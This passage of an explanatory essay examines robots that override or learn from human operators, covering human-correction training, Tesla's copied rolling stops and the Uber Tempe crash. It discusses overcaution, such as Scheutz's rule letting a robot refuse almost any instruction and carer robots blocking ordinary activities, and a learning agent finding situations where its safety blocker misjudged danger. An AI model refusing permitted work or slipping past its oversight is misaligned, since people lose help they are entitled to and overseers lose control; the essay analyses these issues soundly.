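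Calvin has a similar problem in Asimov's story. One of the modified robots hides among 62 ordinary ones of the same model. She drops a weight towards a volunteer to see which robot fails to help, and all 63 rush to save him.

When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and they find that this does not identify the right one. Each of the three explanations in the table adds only a few instructions to a description of the behaviour itself, so they are among the shortest possible. Any sensible explanation also has an opposite of about the same length, in which she wants the reverse and chooses the reverse of what she wants, so her behaviour is the same.

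They argue, without a full proof, that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones because it has to specify when people go wrong and by how much. In one experiment they cite, people's willingness to pay for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers, and more so for chocolate than for wine. An accurate account of a person would need many details like this. The argument is plausible, but it depends on what counts as a sensible explanation, which nobody has defined precisely.

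### Three ways round the problem

People often agree about whether someone has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions that do not come from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions and suggest building some into machines. At the press, a robot that assumes nobody wants a crushed hand can reject the first explanation in the table. If it also assumes that people usually choose sensibly, it can reject the second and third. The remaining explanation is that the operator wants to straighten the blank and has overlooked the moving arm.

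But the assumptions have to be right. The robot with the first-aid kit also assumed that its owner usually chose sensibly, and it went wrong because its list of what she might care about was too short.

The robot could also ask her. Her answer is itself behaviour, so it helps only if the robot assumes that she is honest and knows her own mind. That is usually reasonable, although Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's statements about their values changed with the order of the questions. But a worker who believes the arm will stop by itself will answer that she meant to reach in. It would be better to ask whether she expects the arm to stop, because a wrong answer would reveal her mistake. The operator in HSE's example who let a tank overflow would have answered wrongly if asked how soon it would be full. The last second before contact is too late for questions, so the robot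 would have to ask before the task or after it had stopped the arm.

A robot can also use physical injury as its standard, since most people want to avoid it whatever else they want. Winfield's robot did this, and it needed no information about where the stand-in was trying to go. Sharkey (2017), in *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, objects that such rules focus on short-term physical safety and miss psychological or long-term harm. She also doubts that a robot could recognise harm reliably in general. Neither objection matters much at a press, where engineers can measure the gap and the force. The standard is weaker where people knowingly accept an injury or the risk of one, as surgical patients do and the researchers in Asimov's story did.

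### The charge of paternalism

Paternalism means overriding people's choices for their own good. The charge of paternalism is strongest in assistive robotics, where the person may depend on the robot every day. Sharkey points out that a robot caring for a vulnerable older person might have to decide which of that person's activities to prevent.

Deng describes a small humanoid robot that reminds patients to take their medicine. If a patient refuses, letting her skip the dose could harm her, but insisting would override her decision. The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson trained a system on similar cases that ethicists had already resolved. According to Sharkey, the system learned that a health worker should challenge a refusal only if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would harm her or deprive her of a great deal of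 benefit. A patient who understands the consequences may therefore refuse, but somebody still has to judge whether she understands them.

In *Why robots need to be able to say 'No'* (2016), the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz describes robot controls with a general rule that a robot may refuse an instruction if following it could possibly cause harm. Almost any action could possibly cause harm, so this rule alone would let a robot refuse nearly everything. Scheutz accepts that robots also need to reason about context and what people intend.

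Even a robot that only gives advice can put pressure on people. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) names the erosion of autonomy as one of the main risks of robots that adapt to individual users. It cites healthcare research in which people trusted a physical robot more than a tablet and followed its instructions more readily. A warning from a robot carer may therefore influence a patient more than the same words on a screen. Sharkey concludes that robots should be kept out of situations that require moral competence.

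Defenders of intervention reply that stopping an accident does not override what the person wants. John Stuart Mill made this argument in *On Liberty* (1859). If a man is about to step onto a bridge known to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him, others may pull him back without violating his liberty, because he does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, they should warn him and let him decide, unless he is a child, delirious, or too absorbed to think properly.

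Mill's test supports stopping the press, because there is about a second to act and the worker is absorbed in straightening the blank. The test does not support forcing medicine on a patient, who has time to hear a warning and think about it. The cases between them are harder because the robot can only estimate the probability of harm, and Mill gives no figure for how certain a danger must be to justify force.

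A wrong intervention also does more harm in a home than at a press. If the filter stops the arm unnecessarily, the worker loses a few seconds. A robot carer that takes the kettle away whenever it predicts a spill could stop an older woman from ever making her own tea, and it would never learn whether she could have managed.

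## Robots trained on human corrections

A robot that overrules its operator has to judge whether the operator is mistaken. Many current systems avoid this problem by having the robot do the task while a person watches, and the robot learns from the person's corrections. At the press, the arm would load the blank while the worker stood back with a remote control. The arm's errors would bend a blank or jam the machine, but her hand would be nowhere near the gap.

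### How the loop works

In one version of DAgger, the method of Ross and colleagues, software decides at random, many times a second, whether the half-trained robot's command or the expert's goes through. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, point out that this suits people badly. A driver who turns the wheel and feels no response, or a late one, starts to steer differently, and the recordings get worse. In their version (HG stands for human-gated), the person has full control from the moment of takeover until they give it back:

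1. A person demonstrates the task, and the robot learns a first policy by behaviour cloning.
2. The robot runs the policy while the person watches.
3. When the person thinks the robot has got into an unsafe situation, they take over and steer it back to a safe one.
4. The system records each situation and the person's action during the takeover, then the person hands control back.
5. After a set of runs, the engineers add these recordings to the earlier data, retrain the policy and return to step 2.

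Kelly and colleagues compared three training methods on a real car that had to weave between parked cars. The parked cars existed only in software, and a safety driver monitored the car throughout, so the half-trained policy could hit an obstacle without damaging anything. Each method started from the same 10,000 demonstrated actions and received up to 10,000 more. In the road tests, the policy trained by behaviour cloning left the road six times and had one collision. DAgger's policy left the road once and had one collision, and the policy trained on human takeovers did neither. Kelly and colleagues warn that they had too little road data for firm conclusions.

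The loop has changed little since. Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used it in *DeMaVLA* to teach a two-armed robot to fold shirts, skirts, trousers and towels. Their policy is a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. They first trained it on about 5,000 hours of demonstrations of many tasks. Then they let it fold laundry while an operator took over whenever it became unsafe, unstable or clearly inefficient, and trained it further on the corrections. It folded 92.5% of the test items, compared with 76.3% for an older model they had also trained on folding. The models also differed in design and earlier training, so the comparison does not show how much the corrections contributed.

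### Who decides when to take over

In these systems the person decides when to correct the robot, so somebody has to watch all the time. If the robot asks for help instead, one person could look after several robots. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) bases these requests on novelty (how unfamiliar the situation is) and risk (how likely the robot is to fail).

A robot that asks for help needs some measure of its own uncertainty. Kelly and colleagues trained several networks on the same data and used the disagreement between them as a measure of doubt. The system recorded the doubt at each human takeover, and they set a threshold at the average over the last quarter of takeovers. In simulation, a policy that started in situations below the threshold had about a twelfth as many collisions per metre as one that started above it, and left the road about a twentieth as often.

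However, the networks can all agree and still be wrong. If every demonstration at the press showed a hand in the gap, the situation would be familiar and doubt would be low, but a person watching could still object.

*UniIntervene++* (2026) gives most of the human watcher's job to software. A second learning program decides when to take over from the robot, what to do, and when to hand control back. A person can still step in for safety.

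### Corrections compared with more clean demonstrations

Clean demonstrations contain few recoveries. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RaC*, examined a sample of DROID, a widely used collection of robot demonstrations, and found a recovery in under 4% of the runs. They therefore gave their operators two rules for taking over from the robot. First, the operator moves the robot back to a position it knows from the demonstrations before completing the current step of the task. Second, the run ends after that step, because later steps would start from situations that the person had partly created.

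Moving back undoes progress, which an ordinary demonstrator would avoid, but it teaches the robot to retry. Suppose the robot gets a hanger into a shirt collar on 60% of attempts, and each attempt is independent. With three attempts, it succeeds 94% of the time. This only works if the robot can try again after a failure, as it can with a shirt but not after crushing someone's hand.

On a shirt-hanging task, the trained robot succeeded in 78.3% of 60 trials after training on five hours of data. Another laboratory had reached 75.0% on a similar task with about 89 hours of clean demonstrations. The laboratories used different robots and models, so the eighteenfold difference in data is only a rough guide. In a fairer comparison on the same robot, Hu and colleagues' method needed at most half as much data as clean demonstrations. It also did better than corrections collected in the style of HG-DAgger.

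Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *EgoRecovery*, measured recovery directly by starting the robot in a failed position, such as with a misplaced disk. They used four table-top tasks, with 20 trials per task for each kind of start:

| Training data | Success from a normal start | Success from a failed start |
|---|---|---|
| 50 clean robot demonstrations | 37.5% | 0% |
| The same, plus 300 clean demonstrations by human hands | 45.0% | 0% |
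| 50 clean robot demonstrations, plus 50 robot recoveries | 56.3% | 52.5% |
| The same, plus 300 recoveries by human hands | 80.0% | 85.0% |

More clean demonstrations did not help with failed starts. In the last row, people set up the failure by hand and filmed themselves correcting it, which produced about ten times as many recoveries per hour as remote control of the robot. Human hands move differently from grippers, so the robot learned only the timing and size of the correction from these films. It learned the direction and the contact with the object from its own recoveries.

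This is an easy way to get failure data without waiting for a robot to fail or running dangerous trials to stage failures. Hu and colleagues doubt that staged failures resemble the ones a trained robot gets into. Ge and colleagues' results do not settle this, because their test failures were variations on the kinds they had staged for training.

### Learning from the robot's poor attempts as well

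HG-DAgger and RaC discard the data on what the robot did before a takeover. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence kept that data. Their robots made espresso, folded laundry and assembled cardboard boxes.

A person marks each run as a success or a failure. A second network, the value function, then learns to predict from the camera images how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty if the run is going to fail. The system scores an action by comparing the prediction before it with the prediction $N$ steps later:

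$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is what the robot observes at step $t$, $V$ is minus the predicted number of steps remaining, and $r_k$ is −1 for each step. Suppose the network predicts 400 steps to go, and 50 steps later it predicts 330. Then the score is $A_t = -50 - 330 + 400 = 20$, which means the robot is 20 steps ahead of the first prediction. If the robot fumbles and the second prediction is 420, the score is −70. The system labels an action good if its score exceeds a threshold for that task, and poor otherwise.

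The model then trains on all the data, with the label as an extra input. When the robot is working, the software sets the label to "good", so the model produces actions like those labelled good in training. This solves the problem that behaviour cloning has with unlabelled failures, because the model learns what poor actions look like without being trained to treat them as good.

The final model completed more than twice as many espressos and varied laundry items per hour as the same model trained only on demonstrations, and it failed about half as often. The robots sometimes improved without corrections. For T-shirts and shorts, they practised with no takeovers in two rounds of 300 runs, and the number folded per hour rose by 50%. In another test, they learned without corrections to stop folding a shirt with its collar face down, and reached 97% success.

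For box assembly, each round combined 600 unaided runs with 360 in which an operator could take over, and output doubled after two rounds. Amin and colleagues did not report results for the same rounds without takeovers, so it is unknown how much of that gain came from the corrections. They see corrections as a way to fix large mistakes and show the robot things it would not try by itself, and the practice runs as a way to improve speed and detail. All these practice errors were minor, such as a crumpled shirt or spilt coffee.

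### When to take over

If the operator takes over early, this prevents damage, but the recording shows little of the failure or how to recover from it. Waiting longer captures more of both but increases the risk of damage. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared early and late takeovers on a real robot arm in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*.

For the early takeovers, the operator wore a headset that drew the robot's planned path for the next 1.5 seconds in the air in front of the gripper. The software refreshed the plan every half second, so the operator could always see at least a second ahead. At the slow speed of 250 mm per second mentioned in OSHA's old directive, the arm travels 25 cm in that second. It would move 17.5 cm before a person with a 0.7-second reaction time responded, leaving 7.5 cm. Without the headset, the operator watched the arm and stepped in when something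 went wrong or looked likely to.

They also compared two ways to learn from the takeovers. One was plain imitation of the person's movements. The other used the fact that the robot's software keeps planning while the person is in control. Each plan the person overrode, $A^-$, starts from the same position as the movement the person actually made, $A^+$, so the two form a pair. Training then reduces

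$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell(A^-) - \ell(A^+)]\big)$$

where $\ell$ measures how badly the policy reproduces a movement, $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how sharp the comparison is. The result is small when the policy reproduces the person's movement well and the rejected plan badly.

Each version trained on five runs with corrections, in addition to a few demonstrations. These are the success rates averaged over four tasks, such as folding a towel or putting a lemon in a drawer, with 25 trials per task:

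| Method of learning | Late takeovers | Early takeovers | Two early runs and three late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the person | 37% | 40% | 52% |
| Comparing with the rejected plan | 31% | 54% | 12% |

With plain imitation, the timing of the person's takeover made almost no difference, and a mixture of timings was best. Early takeovers were clearly better only when the robot also learned from the plans the person had rejected. Imitation combined with learning from rejected plans did badly on mixed data, for no obvious reason. With only five runs, the size of these differences could easily change with another set of recordings.

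Robots trained on late takeovers also often made recovery movements when nothing had gone wrong, such as backing away from an object they were about to grasp correctly. Robots trained on early takeovers did so about a tenth as often. Ge and colleagues dealt with the same problem by training a separate part of their network to recognise when a recovery is needed. When they forced the recovery signal on all the time, success from a normal start fell from 80% to 70%.

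On this evidence, a designer doesn't need to let an error happen for the robot to learn from it, as long as the system records what the robot was about to do. But the result of the blocked plan stays unknown, as it does when a filter blocks a person. The robot normally carries out only the first half second of each plan before making a new one, so an error that the operator predicted at the end of the path might never have happened. The training still treats the operator's guess as correct.

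### Training a model to do the blocking

Because a person cannot watch a learning machine forever, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried to hand this supervision over to a model. They used agents that learned Atari games by trial and error. For each game, they defined one outcome as a catastrophe that the agent must never cause, even at the start of training.

For the first four and a half hours, the game ran slowly and one of the researchers watched every frame. When the agent chose a catastrophic move, the researcher replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty. The team then trained a neural network, the blocker, on the researcher's decisions, and it took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours, with the game at full speed. They set the blocker to block uncertain cases, accepting more false alarms to miss fewer catastrophes.

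In Pong, where moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen counted as a catastrophe, the agent mastered the game without causing one. The blocker even stopped an agent that earlier training had rewarded for moving the paddle there. In Space Invaders, where the agent was not allowed to shoot its own defensive barriers, the agent also caused none. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

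The method failed in Road Runner, where the catastrophe was dying on the first level. Deaths fell from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000, but the agent still died many times. There were many ways to die, and the agent found situations in which the blocker misjudged the danger. Because the blocker learned from the agent's early behavior, a learner that keeps trying new things will tend to find such situations.

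Saunders and colleagues also tested an agent that they penalized heavily for each catastrophe but did not block. In all three games, it caused far fewer catastrophes than an agent without oversight but never stopped completely. They attributed this in Pong to forgetting. After the agent had avoided the danger zone for a while, it lost what it had learned about the zone and had to go back in to relearn it. So a robot that learns from a dangerous mistake may have to repeat it if it forgets.

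Newer systems can store a lesson more permanently. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that writes and revises a robot's control programs as it gains experience. After the robot bumped into a cabinet once, the model added a check for enough room before every turn of the base, and that check stays in the program. But this is a single anecdote, and the model added the check only after the collision.

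Human labour was a further obstacle for Saunders and colleagues, who calculated that other Atari games would need years of a person's time. The blocker also needs many examples of the actions it has to prevent, and these are rare in a well-run workplace. If dangerous reaches at a press happened once a week, collecting a thousand examples would take about 19 years.

They had also chosen catastrophes that a person could avert at the last moment, and slowed the game down to make that possible. Kelly and colleagues likewise consider their method unsuitable where the person cannot quickly recognise and react to danger. The press probably does not meet this condition, because the injury comes about a second after the first sign of danger.

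### The correcting person's own errors

A person who takes over can react late, or take over when nothing was wrong. The correction itself can be clumsy or mistaken. How much damage this does depends on what the system does with the recording:

| System | Robot's actions just before the takeover | Person's correction |
|---|---|---|
| Kelly and colleagues | Discarded | Copied |
| Hu and colleagues | Discarded | Copied, including the move back |
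| Amin and colleagues | Kept, and labelled good or poor by predicted progress | Always labelled good |
| Jiang and colleagues | Discarded, but plans made during the takeover count as rejected | Preferred to the rejected plans |

When people react late, discarding the seconds before a takeover is the safest choice because it keeps the robot from learning to copy its own faulty actions, but it also discards the evidence of what went wrong. *OOPSIERECOVER* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026) uses that evidence. The operator corrects the robot and describes the problem in words, for example that the mug should stay upright. A language model compares the description with the moments before and during the takeover and writes a rule, such as a penalty for tilting the mug while placing it. The robot then uses this rule to choose among its own planned movements, without retraining. With five to eight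 corrections per task, the method averaged 61.0% progress through the tasks on a real robot, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method.

The rule's trigger depends on the operator's timing. The software assumes that the fault prompted the takeover, and sets the trigger at the mildest violation it finds in a short window before the takeover. If the operator reacts so late that the window contains only the worst of the tilting, the rule will also trigger too late. An operator who takes over too readily will produce a rule that interferes with harmless movements.

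Late reactions can also cause a system to treat the wrong action as the mistake. Suppose a robot loosens its grip on a cup, the cup falls a second later, and the operator takes control half a second after that. A system that treats the final second before the takeover as the mistake will penalise the arm's movements around the moment of the fall instead of the loosened grip. Amin and colleagues' value function could do better, since its prediction should decrease when the grip loosens, if it was trained on enough dropped cups to recognise the signs.

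Their treatment of the corrections is less careful. They write that labelling every correction as good is reasonable if experts always correct well, but they admit that even experts cannot guarantee consistent quality. A takeover interrupts the work, and the person has to continue from a position they did not choose. A bad correction still gets the best possible label. *UniIntervene++* describes an earlier method that avoids this assumption. It penalizes the robot when a takeover starts and does not require the correction to be nearly optimal. Clumsy corrections therefore do less harm, but the method still relies on the person having taken over at the right time and for a good reason.

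A missed takeover can be harder to spot than a bad one. Hu and colleagues' system adds any run that succeeds without a takeover to its training data as a good example. If the arm swung close to a coworker's head on the way to hanging the shirt and the operator did not notice, the robot would train on that swing. Saunders and colleagues' blocker has the same weakness, because it learns that every move the person let through was safe. If the operators all think a close pass is normal, none of them will take over to correct it.

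## Tesla's rolling stops and the copying of unsafe habits

Drivers have a habit of this kind at stop signs. Many slow down, look both ways and carry on, although the law requires them to stop. In October 2020 the carmaker Tesla added the same manoeuvre to Full Self-Driving Beta, software that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) calls it a "rolling stop". It let a car pass through an all-way stop, an intersection where every road has a stop sign, at up to 5.6 mph. The software allowed this only if:

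- the driver had enabled the function in the settings
- the car was approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph
- the software detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection
- it detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there
- visibility on the approach was sufficient
- every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less

Otherwise the car came to a full stop.

In January 2022, after two meetings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars and turned off the rolling-stop function through a software update. NHTSA said that failing to stop at a stop sign can increase the risk of a crash. Tesla knew of no crashes, injuries or deaths related to the function. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that there were "no safety issues" and that the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued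 if the view was clear, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 54,000 Vehicles That May Disobey Stop Signs* (2022). Tesla's recall report gives no count of rolling stops, so the absence of known crashes is hard to interpret.

Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who studies the safety of self-driving cars, objected that all-way stops often protect places where children cross without a crossing guard. He asked what would happen if the software dismissed a child as irrelevant or failed to detect one. In either case, the condition about pedestrians would still be met, and the car could roll through the stop. At 5.6 mph it covers 2.5 m every second. A full stop would give the cameras and the driver more time to notice the child, although the car might still set off towards the child afterwards.

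Tesla's engineers wrote the rolling stop as a function with its own setting, so the recall is evidence that the company tolerated a common violation, not that a machine learned the habit by watching people.

The same caution applies to the next recall, since most of the driving rules in that software were still hand-written. In February 2023 Tesla recalled 362,758 cars because the software could break traffic laws in four situations. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023) lists crossing an intersection on a yellow light about to turn red, stopping too briefly at stop signs (particularly at empty intersections), adjusting speed badly where the limit changed, and going straight from a turn-only lane. NHTSA had found the problems in its own tests. It blamed "insufficient adherence to traffic safety laws" (Michigan Public, 2023). Tesla disagreed with the analysis but recalled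 the cars anyway. It had found 18 warranty claims that might be related and knew of no injuries.

### From written rules to copied driving

*Cars that learn from humans*, a chapter of Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023), describes how that changed. A team that included the engineer Dhaval Shroff built a neural network that chose the car's path by imitating human drivers. By early 2023 the network had processed 10 million frames of video from customers' cars. Shroff said Tesla used only recordings of people who had handled a situation well. Human labellers graded the videos, and Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do".

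Version 12 of the software went much further. Musk demonstrated it in a live-streamed drive in August 2023, which Kothari (2023) summarised in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive*. The previous version had over 300,000 lines of hand-written code and the new one had almost none, so no line told the car to stop at a stop sign. Engineers call such a system end-to-end because one network turns camera images into driving. According to Fortune (2025), Tesla introduced it for city driving during 2024 and extended it to all other driving at the end of September.

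During the demonstration, the car slowed at one stop sign, rolled over the painted line and continued. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team, said Tesla's data showed that only 0.5% of people actually stop at stop signs. Musk added that Tesla had "artificially trained" the system to obey the signs because regulators insisted. The 0.5% figure may not be exact, because Elluswamy gave it on a live stream without defining a full stop. But even if the true share were ten times higher, 95% of recorded drivers would still roll through.

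### Why the common action looks correct

Suppose the recordings show 100 drivers at an empty all-way stop, where 95 roll through at 5 mph and five stop. Behaviour cloning that minimises the squared difference between its speed and the drivers' speeds learns the average, 4.75 mph, and rolls through every time. A version that learns how often drivers take each action and samples accordingly stops once in twenty passes on average, while one that always picks the most likely action never stops.

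The training has worked correctly in all of these versions. As with Waymo's network, scoring the policies by how often they agree with the drivers would favour the worse one, because a policy that always rolls would score 95% and one that always stops would score 5%.

Crashes provide almost no warning either. If one rolling stop in ten million ended in a collision, there would be about a 90% chance that a million recorded rolling stops included no collisions.

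Corrections may even make a car's driving less safe. Musk made the number of miles between human interventions the team's main measure of progress. A driver who rolls through stop signs has no reason to intervene when the car does the same. On a test drive in April 2023, according to Isaacson, Musk tapped the accelerator because the car yielded too readily at a four-way stop. A system that learned from such corrections would learn to wait less. Scoring actions by progress, as Amin and colleagues did with their laundry-folding robots, has the same defect, because a car that rolls through stop signs reaches its destination sooner.

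### Filtering, labelling and hard rules

In 2022 Tesla could remove the rolling stop by switching off a function. An end-to-end network has no such function, so its designers have to change its training data or add a rule that limits what it can do.

Kothari does not describe how Tesla trained the stops in. The obvious method is to show the network the rare full stops many times over. With the 100 drivers above, the numbers are:

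| Times each full stop appears | Share of examples that stop | Speed learned by averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.75 mph |
| 19 | 50% | 2.5 mph |
| 361 | 95% | 0.25 mph |

If full stops make up 0.5% of the examples, as Elluswamy's figure suggests, each one would have to appear 199 times for full stops to make up half. Even then, a network that averages the examples would still roll through the stop, but more slowly.

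Filtering out every roll avoids averaging rolls with full stops, and it is easy at a stop sign because a program can check whether the recorded speed reached zero. But the few drivers who stopped may have done so for a reason, such as a car coming from the left. A network trained only on them would then have hardly any examples of an empty intersection, and if some rolls slip past the filter, it may learn to stop only for traffic. That would be close to the rule Tesla had to withdraw in 2022, except that the network would have learned it from data. The remedy is to collect examples of full stops at empty intersections, if necessary by paying people to make them.

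Filtering by general quality is weaker, because a passenger might well give five stars to a driver who rolls smoothly through an empty intersection. The instructions given to the people who grade the clips matter just as much. InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore ‘No Turn On Red’ Signs* summarises a Business Insider report based on interviews with 17 current and former Tesla labellers. Some said the company had told them to disregard signs that banned U-turns or right turns on red. One thought the aim was to make the car drive "like a human would". Quartz quotes the report's explanation that these workers would therefore not train the system to obey the signs. The Next Web (2026) describes a Reuters investigation in which at least five former labellers said they had routinely seen clips of Teslas speeding with the software in control, and that engineers and managers gave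 the problem low priority. These are workers' accounts, and they do not show how much the instructions changed the cars' behaviour.

Labelling keeps rolling stops in the data but marks them as violations, much as some of the robot-arm methods mark failures. The network can then still learn from a rolling driver how to approach the line, steer and watch for cross traffic, while the label marks the part it should not copy. But labelling doesn't help with violations that the graders consider normal.

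A hard rule outside the network would stop the car at every detected stop sign, whatever the drivers in the data did. It fails if the cameras miss the sign, and rules without exceptions can leave a car stuck. Shroff persuaded Musk of the learned approach with a road full of bins, fallen cones and debris, where the car had to cross lane lines to get through. A good driver would cross them too. Such cases are a reason to allow exceptions when the road is blocked, but not to roll through a clear intersection. At a stop sign the law is definite and a program can measure compliance, so a hard rule seems the best remedy there, supported by better data. For habits such as following too closely, where the right distance depends on the situation, designers will need to rely more on labels.

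### Investigations in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by Teslas with the software engaged, covering about 2.88 million cars. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) lists 58 incidents, with 14 crashes or fires, 23 injuries, and no deaths. In most of the incidents, a car entered an intersection on a red light or moved into a lane for oncoming traffic. Several of the red-light incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. By December the number of reports had risen to 80, according to EVMagz.

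That month NHTSA sent Tesla a long request for information. Violations are hard to find afterwards unless somebody complains or crashes, and in January 2026 Tesla asked for more time, partly because a keyword search for violations had left 8,313 records for staff to check by hand (Tesla, 2026).

Copying probably doesn't explain much of this. Few people drive into oncoming traffic out of habit, and at least some of the cars that ran a red light had first come to a complete stop, which drivers who run red lights don't usually do. Misreading signals and lanes is a more likely cause.

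Speeding fits the copying explanation better. In September 2026 NHTSA received a petition, covering about 1,000 cars, alleging that Tesla's driverless taxis exceed the limit in active school zones. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the petition rests on three social media videos and that NHTSA counts four incidents and no crashes. NHTSA has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to open a formal investigation. In October, La Opinión's *Tesla enfrenta nuevas dudas por sus robotaxis en zonas escolares* (2026) still listed the review of red-light and wrong-lane incidents as a separate concern. Even if the cars do speed, the cause might be a setting, a misread sign or the training data.

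A fatal crash in New Jersey leaves similar questions open. On 6 July 2025 a Tesla Model 3 failed to stop at a stop sign and hit another car, killing the other car's 82-year-old driver. Electrek's *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* matched the crash to a federal record in which Tesla confirmed that driver assistance was engaged and logged a pre-crash speed of 4 mph. That speed would fit a rolling stop but would hardly explain a fatal impact. Tesla withheld the software version and the account of the crash, so nobody outside the company and the official inquiry can tell which system was on or whether it was at fault.

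### The case for driving like everybody else

The argument for copying people's violations is that a car is safest when other drivers can predict it. A car that keeps to the speed limit while everyone else drives faster forces them to brake and overtake, and a driver who expects the car ahead to roll through a stop sign may run into it when it stops.

Tesla's *Article 39*, a safety dossier for European regulators, makes a version of this argument about speed. Tesla asks for permission to exceed the detected speed limit in certain cases to suit the surrounding traffic. It examined 708 randomly chosen European samples in which the car was over the limit. In 98% of the high-speed cases, the car drove no faster than the median of the surrounding traffic. This shows only that the car conformed to other drivers, and it would do equally well on this measure if those drivers were reckless.

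The dossier also reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on the type of road. A difference this large would be a good reason to tolerate some violations if the software caused it. But Tesla acknowledges that it could not adjust for weather, traffic density or time of day. A person was also supervising throughout, so the figures describe the car and driver together. Citing Reuters, Senator Markey's office (2026) called the analysis behind Tesla's safety claims weak and misleading in a letter to NHTSA.

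The argument is weak at an all-way stop, whatever its merits on a motorway. Braking from 5.6 mph to zero and accelerating back, both at a gentle 2 m/s², takes about 1.3 seconds longer than rolling on at 5.6 mph, plus however long the car waits. Because there is a sign, a following driver can expect the car to stop, and so can a child crossing the road, who gains nothing from smoother traffic flow.

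Speed limits leave more room for compromise. Dagens PS's *Teslas robottaxi under lupp* reported in October 2026 that Tesla had promised to keep its cars within 10% of the limit as it sought European approval. Such a cap sets a fixed limit on the speeding a car can copy from human drivers, but driving 10% faster still lengthens the braking distance by 21%.

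## The Uber test car that left emergency braking to its operator

Uber expected the people it paid to sit in its self-driving test cars to catch whatever the software got wrong, as Tesla expects of its drivers. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars hit and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash from the car's recordings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

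The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. It was on a fixed test route that the company's cars had covered about 50,000 times. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

### The last six seconds

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's label for the woman | What happened |
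|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 44 | None yet | The operator looks down |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Radar detects the woman |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Software assumes she is stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Software assumes she is stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Software predicts she will drive along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Prediction switches too |
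| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Software assumes she is stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Software predicts she will ride along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | She is partly in the car's lane, and the software plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | She is fully in the car's path, steering round her is no longer possible, and a one-second delay begins |
| About 1 | | Bicycle | The operator looks up |
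| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | The delay ends, an alarm sounds, and the software plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Bicycle | The operator turns the wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had slowed a little before the impact, but only because its route included a right turn at the next intersection.

The software predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever it changed the object's label. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, most of them apparently standing still. The design also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, which the NTSB gives as a reason why the software never labelled her a pedestrian or predicted her path correctly.

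### Why the car did not brake hard

Uber's software defined an emergency as a situation that needed braking harder than 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g), or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. It then followed three steps:

1. It held back the brakes for one second, without warning the operator, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path.
2. If the operator had not taken over and braking within those limits could still prevent the collision, it braked to the limits.
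3. If braking within the limits could not prevent the collision, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually.

The third step meant that the car braked gently in the worst emergencies, when hard braking could have made the impact less severe.

Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently when it didn't need to. This was a reasonable concern because real emergencies are so rare. If a car met one every 100,000 miles and its software wrongly detected one every 5,000 miles, 20 of every 21 emergency stops would be unnecessary, and each would put the driver behind at risk. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in self-driving mode, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, although the NTSB does not report how many of these followed a sudden stop.

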